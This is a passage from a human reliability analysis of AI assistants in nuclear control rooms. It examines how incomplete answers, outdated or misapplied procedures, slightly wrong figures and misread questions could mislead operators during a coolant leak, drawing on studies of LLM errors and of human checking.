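If a model lists three possible causes and omits the real one, the operator's only clue is that all three turn out to be wrong, which takes time to establish. Even then, the operator might conclude that one of the checks was faulty rather than that the list was incomplete. A colleague who has not seen the list is more useful than a supervisor who has, because the supervisor starts from the same three causes. A list of causes that the operator wrote before asking the model also helps, but a crew in the middle of a leak may not want to take the time to write one.

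### Incomplete answers and missed alarms

An incomplete answer, like a missed alarm, leaves the operator without information they need, but it arrives when the operator is already looking for information and may end the search. If the assistant returned nothing, the operator would open the procedure to find the valve number and would probably read the pump step while looking. An answer of "Close V-214 at 140 bar" seems to leave the operator no reason to open the procedure.

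The claim is that an operator is less likely to find the missing item when the assistant gives an incomplete answer than when it gives no answer. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here measured both probabilities in the same task.

The closest support comes from Skitka's flying task, in which students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. But the aided students received no advice at all about these events, rather than a partial answer. The 2015 process-control experiment doesn't test the claim, because its participants could see that their advice was gone. Stein (2026) suggests in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that people may search less widely for other explanations once a system has framed the likely problem, which would produce the effect. Stein presents this as a risk, not a measured effect, and is writing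 about reviewers of nuclear safety documents, who have months rather than minutes.

The NOHARM study, however, included a randomized trial in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Plans scored higher if they included the actions that the expert panel thought necessary. Scores were higher in the two conditions that allowed AI, which is some evidence that the model's incomplete answers supplied more good ideas than they displaced.

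But s₁ depends on what happened to the particular actions that the model left out, and the average does not show that. The physicians who used AI exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, so they can't have pressed it much for what it had missed. They also often omitted good recommendations that it had made.

Omitting a step may have a different effect from omitting a cause. An answer that omits a step is harmful because it replaces a search that would have led the operator straight to the procedure. When an answer omits the right cause, an operator who would have thought of only one explanation might still do better with three suggestions than with none.

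A simulator experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give one group of crews no answer during the leak, a second group the answer without the pump step, and a third group the same answer with a note that it covers only the valve and the pressure. They would count how many crews in each group stop the pump before closing V-214. The first two groups would give estimates of s₀ and s₁, and the third would show whether disclosing the gap leads operators to return to the procedure.

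## Outdated and misapplied procedures

Sending an operator back to the written procedure helps only if they open the right one. A plant's files may hold withdrawn editions, procedures for neighbouring units and manufacturers' generic instructions. An assistant that searches all of them can return a genuine instruction that is wrong for the job. In the leak this could happen in three ways:

| Form | The assistant's answer | Where the instruction is right | What exposes the error |
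|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded revision | "Stop the pump and close V-214 at 125 bar" | In the previous edition of this plant's procedure | The edition now in force |
| Another plant or model | "Close V-214 at 140 bar; the pump may keep running" | At a sister plant, where a bypass pipe protects the pump | The list of plants or equipment that the document covers |
| Entry conditions not met | "Leave V-214 open and add water to the main circuit" | In this plant's current procedure, for a reactor that is shut down and cold | The state of the reactor |

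An entry condition is something that must be true before the crew may use a procedure or a section of it. Checking the edition catches only the superseded revision. It can miss the sister plant's document, which may be the latest edition, and it misses the advice to add water, which comes from the right plant's current procedure.

### A landing procedure no longer in force

People can apply withdrawn procedures even without advice from software. On 17 July 2007, a TAM Airlines Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Congonhas airport in São Paulo. One of its two thrust reversers, which turn an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft, was locked out of use. The aircraft left the runway at speed and hit buildings, killing everyone on board and others on the ground. According to the accident summary *A320, São Paulo Congonhas Brazil, 2007*, the thrust lever of the engine with the locked reverser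 was above idle. By design, that prevented the ground spoilers from deploying and the automatic brakes from working.

The investigators could not determine why the lever was there. One hypothesis, given in an extract from their findings in the accident archive BAAA, is that the pilot tried to follow a procedure no longer in force for landing with a locked reverser. Under that procedure, pilots moved both levers to idle at about 10 feet and, after touchdown, used the working reverser while the other lever stayed at idle.

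The old procedure alone can't explain the accident, because it also kept the second lever at idle, so the pilot would have had to make a further mistake while carrying it out. If the hypothesis is right, though, the pilot was following instructions that had once been correct, and the first sign of trouble was that the aircraft did not slow down.

### Old guidance in the training text

A model learns from text written over many years, so it can repeat guidance that has since changed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* using medical guidelines, which professional bodies revise much as plants revise procedures. Each of their 721 multiple-choice questions covered a point where a newer guideline differed from an older one. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations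 found in neither guideline, and "I don't know".

The 14 models chose the current recommendation 45% to 71% of the time. GPT-5 chose the superseded one in 15% of cases, and the worst small model did so in 27%. Every model chose the superseded option more often than the two invented alternatives combined.

Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text. Plant staff therefore can't assume that a model will be accurate on a revision because it came out before the cutoff. Most plant procedures are also not public, so a model is more likely to have been trained on generic documents or those of other plants.

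A model may also give the old answer when it could have given the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined such cases in four models, using questions about who holds a particular position. Adding the date to the prompt produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. This remedy is untested for technical instructions.

### Searches that ignore the edition

Retrieval, which is meant to give the model the current text, can return an outdated edition instead, because two editions of the same step may differ in a single figure and match the question about equally well. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) reports a test of 100 questions about 34 software documents that existed in several versions. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, ordinary retrieval answered 55% correctly, while a system that first filtered the passages by version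 answered all 20 correctly. The same team built the system and the test, so the system may well score lower on other documents. An operator dealing with a leak is also unlikely to mention an edition, so the software would have to add it to the search.

A search often finds outdated and current passages together. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025, *HoH*) built questions from facts that had changed in Wikipedia articles. They gave the models the current date and the date of each document's last change, and instructed them to prefer the newest information. Even so, adding outdated passages to the current ones lowered the models' scores by at least 20%. The models usually admitted uncertainty when the search found nothing, but they tended to give confident wrong answers when it found only outdated passages.

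Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured the harm that a single outdated document does. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They gave each model one outdated document and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without help. With no instruction about how to use the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they already knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A much stronger model, GPT-5.5, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document.

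Telling an assistant to rely on the retrieved text is a natural defence against fabrication, but it makes a withdrawn edition more harmful when the assistant retrieves one. Models in the same study followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so the instruction is worth having if the collection contains no outdated documents.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. For 50 of the reversals, they showed a model the same old document twice, once with a date on which the guidance was still valid and once with a later date. They measured

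G = R(valid) − R(expired)

where R is the share of answers that follow the old document. A model that adjusts perfectly has a G of 1, and one that ignores the dates has a G of 0. Dates alone made little difference. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

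A model that has both editions and recognises the change may still apply it incompletely. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The best model's answers (GPT-5.6 Sol) reflected the revision in 98.0% of cases but applied it fully in only 77.9%.

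Full application of a revision is a strict standard. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and judged that 144 applied the revision incompletely, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong. Across all the revisions, the model kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was about 10% when the revision changed which patients a recommendation covered and 3% when it added something new. In a plant, the equivalent of a change in coverage would be a step that now applies to fewer units or situations. Some answers also mixed the old and new editions. In the leak example, such an answer might combine the current pump instruction with the old limit of 125 bar.

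### General knowledge against the specific document

Models can also give a document too little weight. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a document contradicted what they had learned in training, even on tasks that called for the document's version. Other studies found that models nearly always followed the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to the quality of the evidence. In one experiment, models kept their original answer 47% of the time when a name in a passage was swapped, while in another, they followed the passage 96% of the time when it supported the contrary answer in fluent prose.

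Procedure steps are terse and rarely include reasons, so they may resemble the first experiment more than the second. If so, a model could retrieve the right page and still give an answer that suits most plants instead of the one on the page.

### AeroCopilotBench

The fullest test of general knowledge against equipment-specific procedures comes from light aviation. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit of either the single-engine Cessna 172S or the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. A captain flies the aircraft, while the model reads the instruments and sends commands to operate the fuel, electrical and other systems.

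The researchers took 12 emergency scenarios from the two aircraft's handbooks and varied the starting conditions to make 73 tasks. They also derived 259 safety constraints from the handbooks, such as keeping the cabin vents closed until a fire is out. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal and broke no constraint, and correcting a violation later did not cancel it. Twelve models attempted each task three times, which gave 2,628 runs.

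The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3% of its runs. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 (66.6%) achieved the essential outcome of the procedure but left other required settings wrong. Another 516 missed an essential outcome, and 20 met every goal but broke a safety constraint.

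Yuan and colleagues then reviewed all 557 failed runs of four models whose written reasoning they could read. In 54.4% of them, the model acted inconsistently without giving a reason. It either omitted a step that it had carried out in another run of the same scenario, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one. In 39.1%, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook. A run could fall into more than one category.

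Some of the wrong reasons recurred. At least three of the four models gave the same kind of reason in each of these cases:

- During an electrical fire in the Cessna, they opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on. The handbook includes that step, but only once the fire is out.
- After the fire was out, they left equipment such as the standby battery or cabin heat off because there had been a fire. The handbook turns these back on if the flight needs electrical power.
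- During a voltage fault in the Cessna, they left a group of radios and navigation instruments on because a pilot needs them. The handbook switches that group off to reduce the electrical load.
- During an engine fire in the Piper, they closed the cowl flap, which controls airflow around the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen. The handbook opens it.
- When a propeller on the Piper turned too fast, they shut the engine down. The handbook keeps it running at reduced power, and the shutdown steps belong to the checklist for a failed engine.

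Opening the vents early, leaving the battery off and shutting down the engine are misapplied procedures under the five-kind classification, because each is a real instruction from the same handbook for a different stage or fault. The cowl flap and radio instructions would count as misapplied only if another document gives them, and otherwise as fabrications. The 39.1% figure is therefore not a rate of misapplied procedures, and much of the 54.4% is closer to omitted content.

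The five reasons came from four scenarios with 20 tasks in total. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on these tasks, compared with 80% on 20 control tasks that the four weakest models had found equally hard. Across all 12 models, a gain of 10 percentage points in overall success was associated with a gain of about 4 points on the tasks with shared wrong reasons and about 14 on the controls. The researchers chose the 20 tasks because of how four models had failed, which partly explains those models' low scores. GPT-5.6-sol was not one of the four, so its 40% is stronger evidence.

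If this pattern holds elsewhere, a better model will omit fewer steps but still make many of the plausible-sounding errors. The pattern is another reason not to rely on a second assistant as a check.

The models in the study worked from their training, without handbook text, so the results are weak evidence of how often a control room assistant given the right page would go wrong. The models also acted directly, whereas an operator would read an assistant's advice first. A pilot who knows the Piper might refuse to close the cowl flap, though one who found the models' reason plausible might not. The simulation covers two light aircraft whose handbooks are public, and the models' training data may have included those handbooks.

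Six of the models also took a multiple-choice test of aviation knowledge and scored between 74% and 89%. In the cockpit, their success rates ranged from 12% to 59%, and they ranked in a different order. A plant that tests an assistant only by asking questions about the plant's procedures could overestimate how well the assistant would guide someone through one.

### What the operator can still notice

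A genuine instruction uses the plant's own terms and puts the steps in a sensible order, so a reader will find it hard to fault. Operators who trained on the previous edition may even find the old limit of 125 bar familiar, while those who have practised only with the current edition are more likely to notice it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that outdated medical advice is harder to detect when it comes with evidence that was valid under earlier standards.

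Checking the source can make an operator more confident in a wrong figure. When the assistant's link opens the withdrawn edition, the text there matches the answer, as the generic document did for 55 psig. The check works only if the operator also confirms the edition, the equipment and the entry conditions, which may mean opening a second document. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026), which describes a search tool for aircraft maintenance, observes that technicians may lose the motivation to search their manuals when the effort seems to outweigh the benefit. An operator who has just found a matching figure will see little benefit in searching further.

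An operator may discover that an instruction is outdated by trying to follow it, but this depends on what has changed. If the plant has replaced a pump's controls, an old step may name a switch that no longer exists. If only a limit has changed, every switch still works as described, so trying the step doesn't reveal the error. Similarly, an operator can follow a sister plant's instruction to leave a pump running unless this plant has an interlock that prevents it.

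The plant's response to wrong advice can look like success. Suppose the pressure falls by 3 bar a minute. A crew that waits for 125 bar instead of 140 loses five of its ten minutes, but if it then works quickly, it isolates the pipe in time and the pressure steadies. The crew sees no sign that the limit was wrong, so the assistant's advice seems good. If the crew follows the advice to add water, the pressure may hold for a while because the new water replaces what is escaping. The crew could conclude that the instruction suits the situation, while coolant continues to flow out of the containment.

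A supervisor helps most by asking a question that the model's answer does not settle, such as "Is that section for a reactor at power?" A supervisor who trained on the same withdrawn edition may agree with the old limit. If the plant did not replace every copy of that edition, the supervisor's copy may also be out of date. The operator and supervisor would then have checked the limit against the same outdated text, so an analyst should assume high dependence between their checks.

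### Document control

Document control is how an organisation makes sure that its staff use only current, approved documents. With paper, this means replacing every copy when a new edition comes out. An assistant adds another copy to update, the indexed passages that it searches. If the plant issues a new edition with a changed limit on Monday but does not update the index until Friday, the assistant will give the old limit to every crew that asks until then, and asking again will not reveal the error.

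The simplest defence is to remove withdrawn editions from the index that operators search. Engineers who need old editions can search a separate index. This doesn't help with documents that are current but belong to another plant, or with a plant that has modified one unit and not yet the other, so that two editions are in force at once. The software also needs a record of which units and equipment each passage covers. It should filter by that record before it looks for similar wording, as VersionRAG did with software versions.

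The wording of the record matters too. Results from Ahmed and colleagues suggest that "issued in 2019" is much less useful to a model than "not valid after 3 March 2024; replaced by edition 7". They also tested a program that favoured recent passages in the search results. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that old documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. When the dates were wrong, the program could favour outdated passages. A plant that relies on such a filter has to check the records as carefully as the procedures, because one wrong entry can mislead every crew.

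The operator can check more quickly that a procedure is current and applicable if the software displays its edition, equipment and entry condition beside the answer, for example "Edition 6, Unit 1, reactor at power". The software should copy this line from the plant's records, because a model writing it could invent the edition number.

Document control can't remove what a model learned in training, and it can't show whether a procedure's entry condition is met. An assistant connected to live plant data could check the condition against the reactor's state. An assistant without that connection could ask the operator whether the reactor is at power before answering, which would take a few seconds.

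A plant can also test the defence before crews depend on it. Ahmed and colleagues recommend testing whether a current document corrects a model that has learned old guidance, and whether an old document misleads a model that would otherwise be right. For the leak, testers could put the withdrawn edition back into a copy of the index, ask for the pressure limit in several wordings, and count how often the answer is 125 bar.

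## Slightly wrong numbers

An assistant that finds the current page of the procedure can still give a wrong number. It may miscopy a figure, mix up units, take a value from the wrong line, or make an arithmetic mistake. The operator sees only a number that looks sensible and can't tell from the screen which of these happened. Checking the number requires a different comparison for each kind of mistake.

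### Where a wrong figure comes from

In the leak, the crew must act when the pressure falls to 140 bar. The assistant's simplest mistake is to change a digit and write 120 bar, a figure that no document contains. Anyone who checks the linked passage, which gives 140, will see the error.

Mistakes with units are usually too large to miss. A pressure of 140 bar is about 2,030 pounds per square inch, and an operator told to wait for 2,030 on a gauge that ends at 200 would notice the error. Mix-ups are more dangerous when the units are almost the same size. An imperial gallon is 20% larger than a US gallon, so if a procedure calls for 500 US gallons of water and the answer drops the word "US", an operator used to imperial gallons adds a fifth too much. The operator can't catch this by checking the number alone, because the procedure also says 500, and has to compare the units as well.

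A value can also come from the wrong line. Suppose the procedure has a table with 140 bar for the leaking pipe and 120 bar for the pipe in the next row. An answer of 120 then has a real source and counts as a misapplied procedure under the decision rule. On the screen it looks the same as a changed digit. The link opens the right page, but that page contains both figures, so an operator who scans it for "120" will find it. The same problem occurs in running text. In the passage behind the 55 psig answer that Mapes and colleagues reported, one sentence contained two plausible pressures, 55 psig and 44.1 psig, the highest pressure expected in the worst accident.

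Finally, the assistant may calculate wrongly from correct inputs. For example, the pressure is 152 bar and falling by 3 bar a minute, and the operator asks how long the crew has until it reaches 140 bar. The right answer is four minutes, but the assistant gives six. No document contains the answer, so the operator can check it only by redoing the calculation. An operator who trusts the assistant's answer loses two of the ten minutes available for isolating the pipe.

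### When a small error does damage

Many wrong values that a competent operator would accept are harmless. For example, almost everyone would accept an answer of 139 bar, and the crew would start 20 seconds late. The errors that matter in a risk model are small enough that operators don't question them but large enough to cross a limit. Whether such errors are possible at a plant depends on its equipment and crew.

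Suppose the pressure falls by 3 bar a minute and the crew needs four minutes to stop the pump and close V-214. With ten minutes available, it can start up to six minutes late, and in that time the pressure falls 18 bar. The gauge has a mark every 2 bar. ibiblio's *Reading analog scales*, a training worksheet, advises against reading a scale more finely than half a division, so the analyst allows 1 bar for the reading. That leaves a margin of 17 bar:

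M = r(T − t) − g

Here r is the rate at which the pressure falls, T the time available, t the time the crew needs, and g the allowance for reading the gauge. Suppose also that the operator would accept any limit from 115 to 150 bar, based on their training.

| Limit in the answer | Does the operator question it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 150 bar | Yes | The operator opens the procedure |
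| 141 to 150 bar | No | The crew isolates the pipe earlier than necessary |
| 139.5 bar | No | Nothing changes, because the gauge can't show half a bar |
| 123 to 139 bar | No | The crew starts late but finishes in time |
| 115 to 122 bar | No | The crew may miss the ten-minute deadline |
| Below 115 bar | Yes | The operator opens the procedure |

The dangerous band is only 8 bar wide, and it changes with the assumptions. If someone has to walk to the valve and the whole job takes seven minutes, the margin shrinks to 8 bar, and every limit from 115 to 131 bar is harmful, including the 125 bar that was harmless for the faster crew. Training can also eliminate the band. If the operator would question any limit below 130 bar, a slightly wrong number is not dangerous for the four-minute crew, because every harmful figure looks wrong.

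Changing one digit of 140 gives 27 possible figures. The operator would question 15 of them, such as 240 or 100. Ten would make the crew act early, 130 would make it act late but still in time, and only 120 would lead to damage. A model doesn't change digits at random, so an analyst can't use 1 in 27 as the probability that a wrong figure is harmful. But an assistant can give wrong numbers much more often than harmful ones.

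### Why a large error can be safer

An answer of 14 bar is further from the truth than 120 bar, but it is safer if the operator questions it. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested how often people question a wrong result. They gave students six arithmetic problems and an on-screen calculator programmed to show false results on two of them. They counted a student as suspicious of a result if the student retyped the calculation or entered the right answer instead of the calculator's.

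In the first study, the false results were 15% too high. For 1994 minus 1942, the calculator showed 60 instead of 52, and 20 of the 94 students who used it became suspicious. For 6,766 divided by 12, it showed 648 instead of 563.83, and 8 of 109 students became suspicious. An error of 15% in the other direction would turn the limit of 140 bar into 119, which is inside the dangerous band. Operators know their plant much better than these students knew the answer to the division, so they would probably notice wrong numbers more often, but the study didn't measure how much more often.

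In the second study, the researchers raised the error to 120%. The subtraction now gave 114, and 53 of 87 users became suspicious. The division gave about 1,240, and still only 16 of 110 users became suspicious.

The size of the error was only part of the explanation. Some students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, and others as a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942. When the researchers compared their studies, the larger error made a clear difference only for the students with the real-life wording, which gave them a reason to doubt 114 because it is an absurd age for a grandmother. An assistant's display might similarly help operators by showing the limit beside the normal pressure and the current reading, so that they see how far the pressure would have to fall.

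A third study added a small prize draw for students who scored well. Scores on the mathematics questions rose, but the students were no more suspicious of the calculator. Students who doubted a result and re-entered the calculation got the same wrong answer, and an operator who asks the assistant the same question twice might too.

Large errors are safer than small ones only if people compare the figure with something. Even at 120%, 34 of the 87 students who used the calculator for the subtraction showed no sign of doubt. Hospital staff also skip comparisons they know they should make. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, 48% of participants did the dosage part of the double check, and the median participant completed one of the check's seven items, though 95% drew up the correct volume.

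An analyst should therefore separately estimate the chance that the operator compares the figure with anything and the chance that the comparison exposes an error of a given size. If only 40% of operators make any comparison, at most 40% will catch the answer of 14 bar, however absurd it is.

### Comparing the answer with its source

An operator reading only the answer has to judge a figure from memory. With the procedure open, the operator only has to see whether two figures match, which is much easier. In *Checking it twice* (White, Trbovich and colleagues, 2010), ten chemotherapy nurses used two versions of a checklist to check drug pumps that another nurse had set up. The researchers had planted errors for them to find.

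The results depended heavily on the kind of comparison. Nurses caught 80% to 90% of the errors in pump settings, which they could find by comparing the pump with the drug label, though the paper's overall totals fit lower rates of roughly 60% to 70%. They caught 45% to 60% of the mismatches between the doctor's order and the label, where the checklist told them to compare the two but not which items to look at. They caught none of the 30 orders that were clinically wrong even though everything matched, which they would have had to notice from their knowledge of treatment. A reminder on the new checklist to stop and ask whether the order made sense did not help.

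An operator who reads "120 bar" without the procedure is in the same position as a nurse with a wrong order. A checklist line such as "compare the pressure limit with step 6" should help more than "verify the answer". When White and colleagues added a specific line to check the patient's wristband, detection of identity errors rose from 15% to 80%.

Comparing numbers by eye is still unreliable. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 students each enter 30 data sheets into a computer after training in one of three methods: typing everything once, typing it once and checking it by eye, or typing it twice. The group that checked by eye made about 30 times as many errors as the group that typed twice, and was not significantly better than the group that didn't check. Of the students who checked by eye, 66% ended up with a wrong value for a common measure of a questionnaire's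 reliability.

The nurses did better than these students, perhaps because the nurses checked a few named items at a time on equipment someone else had set up, while the students looked over long sheets of their own typing. Comparing one pressure limit with one step of a procedure is closer to the nurses' task.

Retyping could work in a control room too. The operator would find the limit in the procedure and type it in, and the software would compare it with the figure in the answer. That takes time, and an operator who has already found the limit no longer needs the assistant for it. Software could instead flag every figure in an answer that doesn't appear in the linked passage. This would catch 120 when the page has only 140, but not when 120 appears in the next row. It would also flag every correct calculation, since the results appear in no document, and operators could learn to ignore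 the flags.

### After the operator adopts the number

Operators discover few small errors by attempting the action, because nothing stops them from waiting for the wrong pressure. If a task involves typing a value into a control system, the system may reject values outside a set range. A range of 100 to 160 bar would reject 14 bar but accept 120 bar.

Sandia National Laboratories' handbook treats check-reading, which means comparing a display with a limit, as a task with its own chance of error. An analyst can use such a value for the chance that the operator misreads the gauge, but it doesn't cover a correct reading against a wrong limit, which needs a separate term in the estimate.

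The plant's response depends on the margin and the delay. A crew that still finishes in time sees nothing wrong, as with the outdated limit of 125 bar. With 120, the first clear sign of trouble comes after the deadline has passed. A wrong pump speed shows in the flow within seconds, and the crew may lose nothing if it can reverse the change. But a wrong amount of a chemical that prevents corrosion might not show for months.

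Medical teams also rarely discover a wrong dose afterwards. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, itself a human reliability analysis, counted 180 drug administrations in simulated emergencies with children. An error reached the patient in 52 of them, usually a wrong dose, concentration or rate, and 27 of the 52 errors were off by more than 25%. Staff noticed 2 of the 52 afterwards. Real patients might give staff more warning, because a simulated child may not react to an overdose as a real one would. Still, the staff missed many large errors while they were busy with something else, as a crew dealing with a leak would be.

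### Whether a second person catches it

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk drugs separately before giving them. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes a randomized simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They gave 1,160 doses, with 640 opportunities to detect planted errors. Nurses who checked alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently found 77.7%. The errors included wrong drugs and other mistakes as well as wrong doses, so these figures don't measure how often nurses catch wrong numbers alone.

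Pairs of nurses caught fewer errors than the roughly 89% expected if each nurse had worked as well as a nurse alone and their failures had been unrelated. Part of the shortfall came from nurses trying less hard when paired. Those with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors alone than as the first checker of a pair, and double checking brought them no significant improvement. It raised experienced nurses' detection rate from 63.2% to 82.5%.

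A plant should therefore not expect much from a second check by a junior operator. It can expect more from two experienced people with separate copies of the procedure, if there is time. Double-checking drugs added almost five minutes per set, but confirming one pressure limit would take less.

Double checks also appear more effective in simulations than in daily work. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarises an earlier simulated trial in which they raised error detection too. But the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that they lead to fewer errors or less harm than a single check, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the two checks were independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that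 nurses carried out required double checks for between about half and nearly all doses. Nurses skipped them when they were short of time or confident in a colleague, and a control-room supervisor could approve a plausible figure without checking it for the same reasons.

### How often models get numbers wrong

A tool that lets the model do arithmetic with an ordinary program should remove most calculation errors. It does not stop the model from copying a figure wrongly or taking one from the wrong row of a table.

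Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) measured something close to pure calculation in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*. They asked four models to predict the output of 427 short computer programs, each with 12 inputs, some of them extreme or invalid. They could check every answer by running the programs. The models all wrote out their reasoning first and got 85% to 98% right, depending on the model and the type of input.

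The researchers sorted the mistakes in the reasoning into nine categories, including calculation errors. Two others, misreading the input and giving a final answer that differed from the model's own reasoning, are closer to copying mistakes. The researchers then tried a tool on the calculation errors, and it corrected 58% of them, a substantial improvement.

The test used 2025 models on software, and newer models probably calculate better. It also differs from a control room in that the programs came with exact inputs, whereas a model answering an operator first has to find the right figures in tables and identify their units. If it takes 120 bar from the wrong row, even a perfect calculation tool will give the time to reach the pressure limit as 10.7 minutes instead of 4, and the decimal place may make the answer look more trustworthy.

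A plant that tests its own assistant should record how far off each wrong number is and in which direction. For the leak, ten answers of 139 bar matter less than one answer of 120 bar.

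## Correct answers to a misread question

An assistant can copy every figure correctly from the current procedure and still mislead the operator, if it answers a question that the operator did not mean to ask. Such an answer may contain no invention, no gap and no wrong value. In the leak, where the crew should stop the pump and then close V-214 at 140 bar, a misreading could start in four ways:

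| Source of the misreading | What the operator types | What the operator means | What the assistant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous term | "Which valve isolates the line?" | The leaking pipe | "V-241", which isolates the intact pipe |
| Wrong unit or train | "Where is the handwheel for V-214?" | The valve in Unit 1 | The room that holds V-214 in Unit 2 |
| Unstated plant condition | "How do I stop the purification pump?" | At once, during a leak | The routine shutdown, which reduces the flow over eight minutes |
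| Earlier topic carried over | "At what pressure do I close the valve?" | V-214 | "120 bar", the limit for V-241, which the operator asked about an hour earlier |

A unit is one reactor with its own systems, and a train is one of several duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the same job. The routine shutdown may be the hardest of these answers to notice, because every step works and the pump stops, but by then eight of the ten minutes have passed.

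People often ask questions without the detail needed to make their meaning clear. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected questions that three junior researchers had put to a research assistant and then reworded because the first answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. The missing detail was often a limit of time, place or subject (45% of the 176) or a precise technical term (37%). A crew with ten minutes would not have time to keep rewording a question until the answer was satisfactory, as these researchers could.

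Vague terms also make the document search worse. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, which a company can run without sending its manuals to an outside service, on 25 problems from the manuals of the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. The search put the right passage among its four results 41% of the time when a question used the manual's own terms, and 19% of the time when it used generic synonyms. The best model gave an answer unrelated to the right procedure in 8% of cases when the question used the right terms and named the manual, in 36% when it did only one of these, and in more than half when it did neither. One question that caused trouble asked what to do if a certain pump "leaks", without saying whether the seals or the pipe fittings were leaking. Some of the wrong answers were probably inventions, so these percentages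 don't measure how often the models misread a question.

### Telling it apart from a misapplied procedure

Almost any true statement answers some question correctly. "V-241" is the right answer to "Which valve isolates the intact pipe?" whatever the operator asked, so the first step of the decision rule needs a limit. An answer counts as a response to a misread question only if it would be right for a question that the operator's words could have meant. If the operator types "the leaking purification line", the words can't mean the intact pipe, so V-241 gets a different label. An answer that ignores a condition the operator did type, such as the pump still running, counts as omitted content instead.

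The rule for telling a misread question from a misapplied procedure fails at a site with two units. Suppose a bypass pipe protects the pump in Unit 2 but not in Unit 1, and an operator in Unit 1 types "Can the pump keep running while I close V-214?" The assistant says yes, which is true of Unit 2. If one control room serves both units, the words could have meant Unit 2, and the label is misread question. If Unit 1 has its own control room, nobody there would mean Unit 2, and the label is misapplied procedure. The label changes even though the question, the answer and the damage to the pump are the same. The software's records may not show which label is right, because the search could have returned the Unit 2 page only for its similar wording, without any step that resembles reading the question.

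It matters little which label the analyst chooses, as long as the choice is consistent, because in both cases the operator has to notice that the page is for the other unit. The developer needs to know the cause, because filtering by unit would fix a bad search, while an ambiguous question may require asking the operator which unit they mean.

An operator can also cause the error alone by typing "V-241" when they mean V-214. The typed question has only one reading, and the assistant answers it. The answer still belongs to this kind because the definition compares it with what the operator meant. The name "misread question" doesn't imply that the software was at fault.

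### Why checking the facts does not catch it

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the line with "V-241 isolates the line, and the limit is 120 bar." Both statements are true of the intact pipe, and the linked procedure for that pipe is current and gives the same valve and limit. A colleague or second assistant who sees only the answer and checks whether V-241 isolates a line at 120 bar will agree with it. The answer is wrong only because it doesn't match what the operator meant, which no document records.

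A checker that sees only the answer has no sensitivity to this error, in the signal detection sense. If it wrongly flags 3% of good answers, it should also flag about 3% of answers to misread questions, by chance. Giving the checker the question helps only if it reads the question differently from the assistant that answered. If both take "the line" to mean the pipe that appears most often in the manuals, they will agree even if the person asking meant another pipe.

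Wen and colleagues came closest to measuring this kind of error. They took questions from three standard test sets and removed details such as the place, the population or the technical terms. They gave the complete and shortened questions to three research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report. A language model scored each report against what the complete question had asked for. Removing all the details at once lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. For the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them barely changed. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for one agent and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant.

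In one example, the complete question was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, the report dealt mostly with patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its score halved. A check of its citations would have covered sources on the wrong subject.

Part of the fall comes from the test's design, because removing all the details from a question often turns it into a different question. Citations that support a claim only half the time are also a poor standard of truth. But the result fits the argument, and the researchers could see the fall only because they had the complete question for comparison. The operator also knows the complete question, but doesn't have it in writing.

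### What can still give it away

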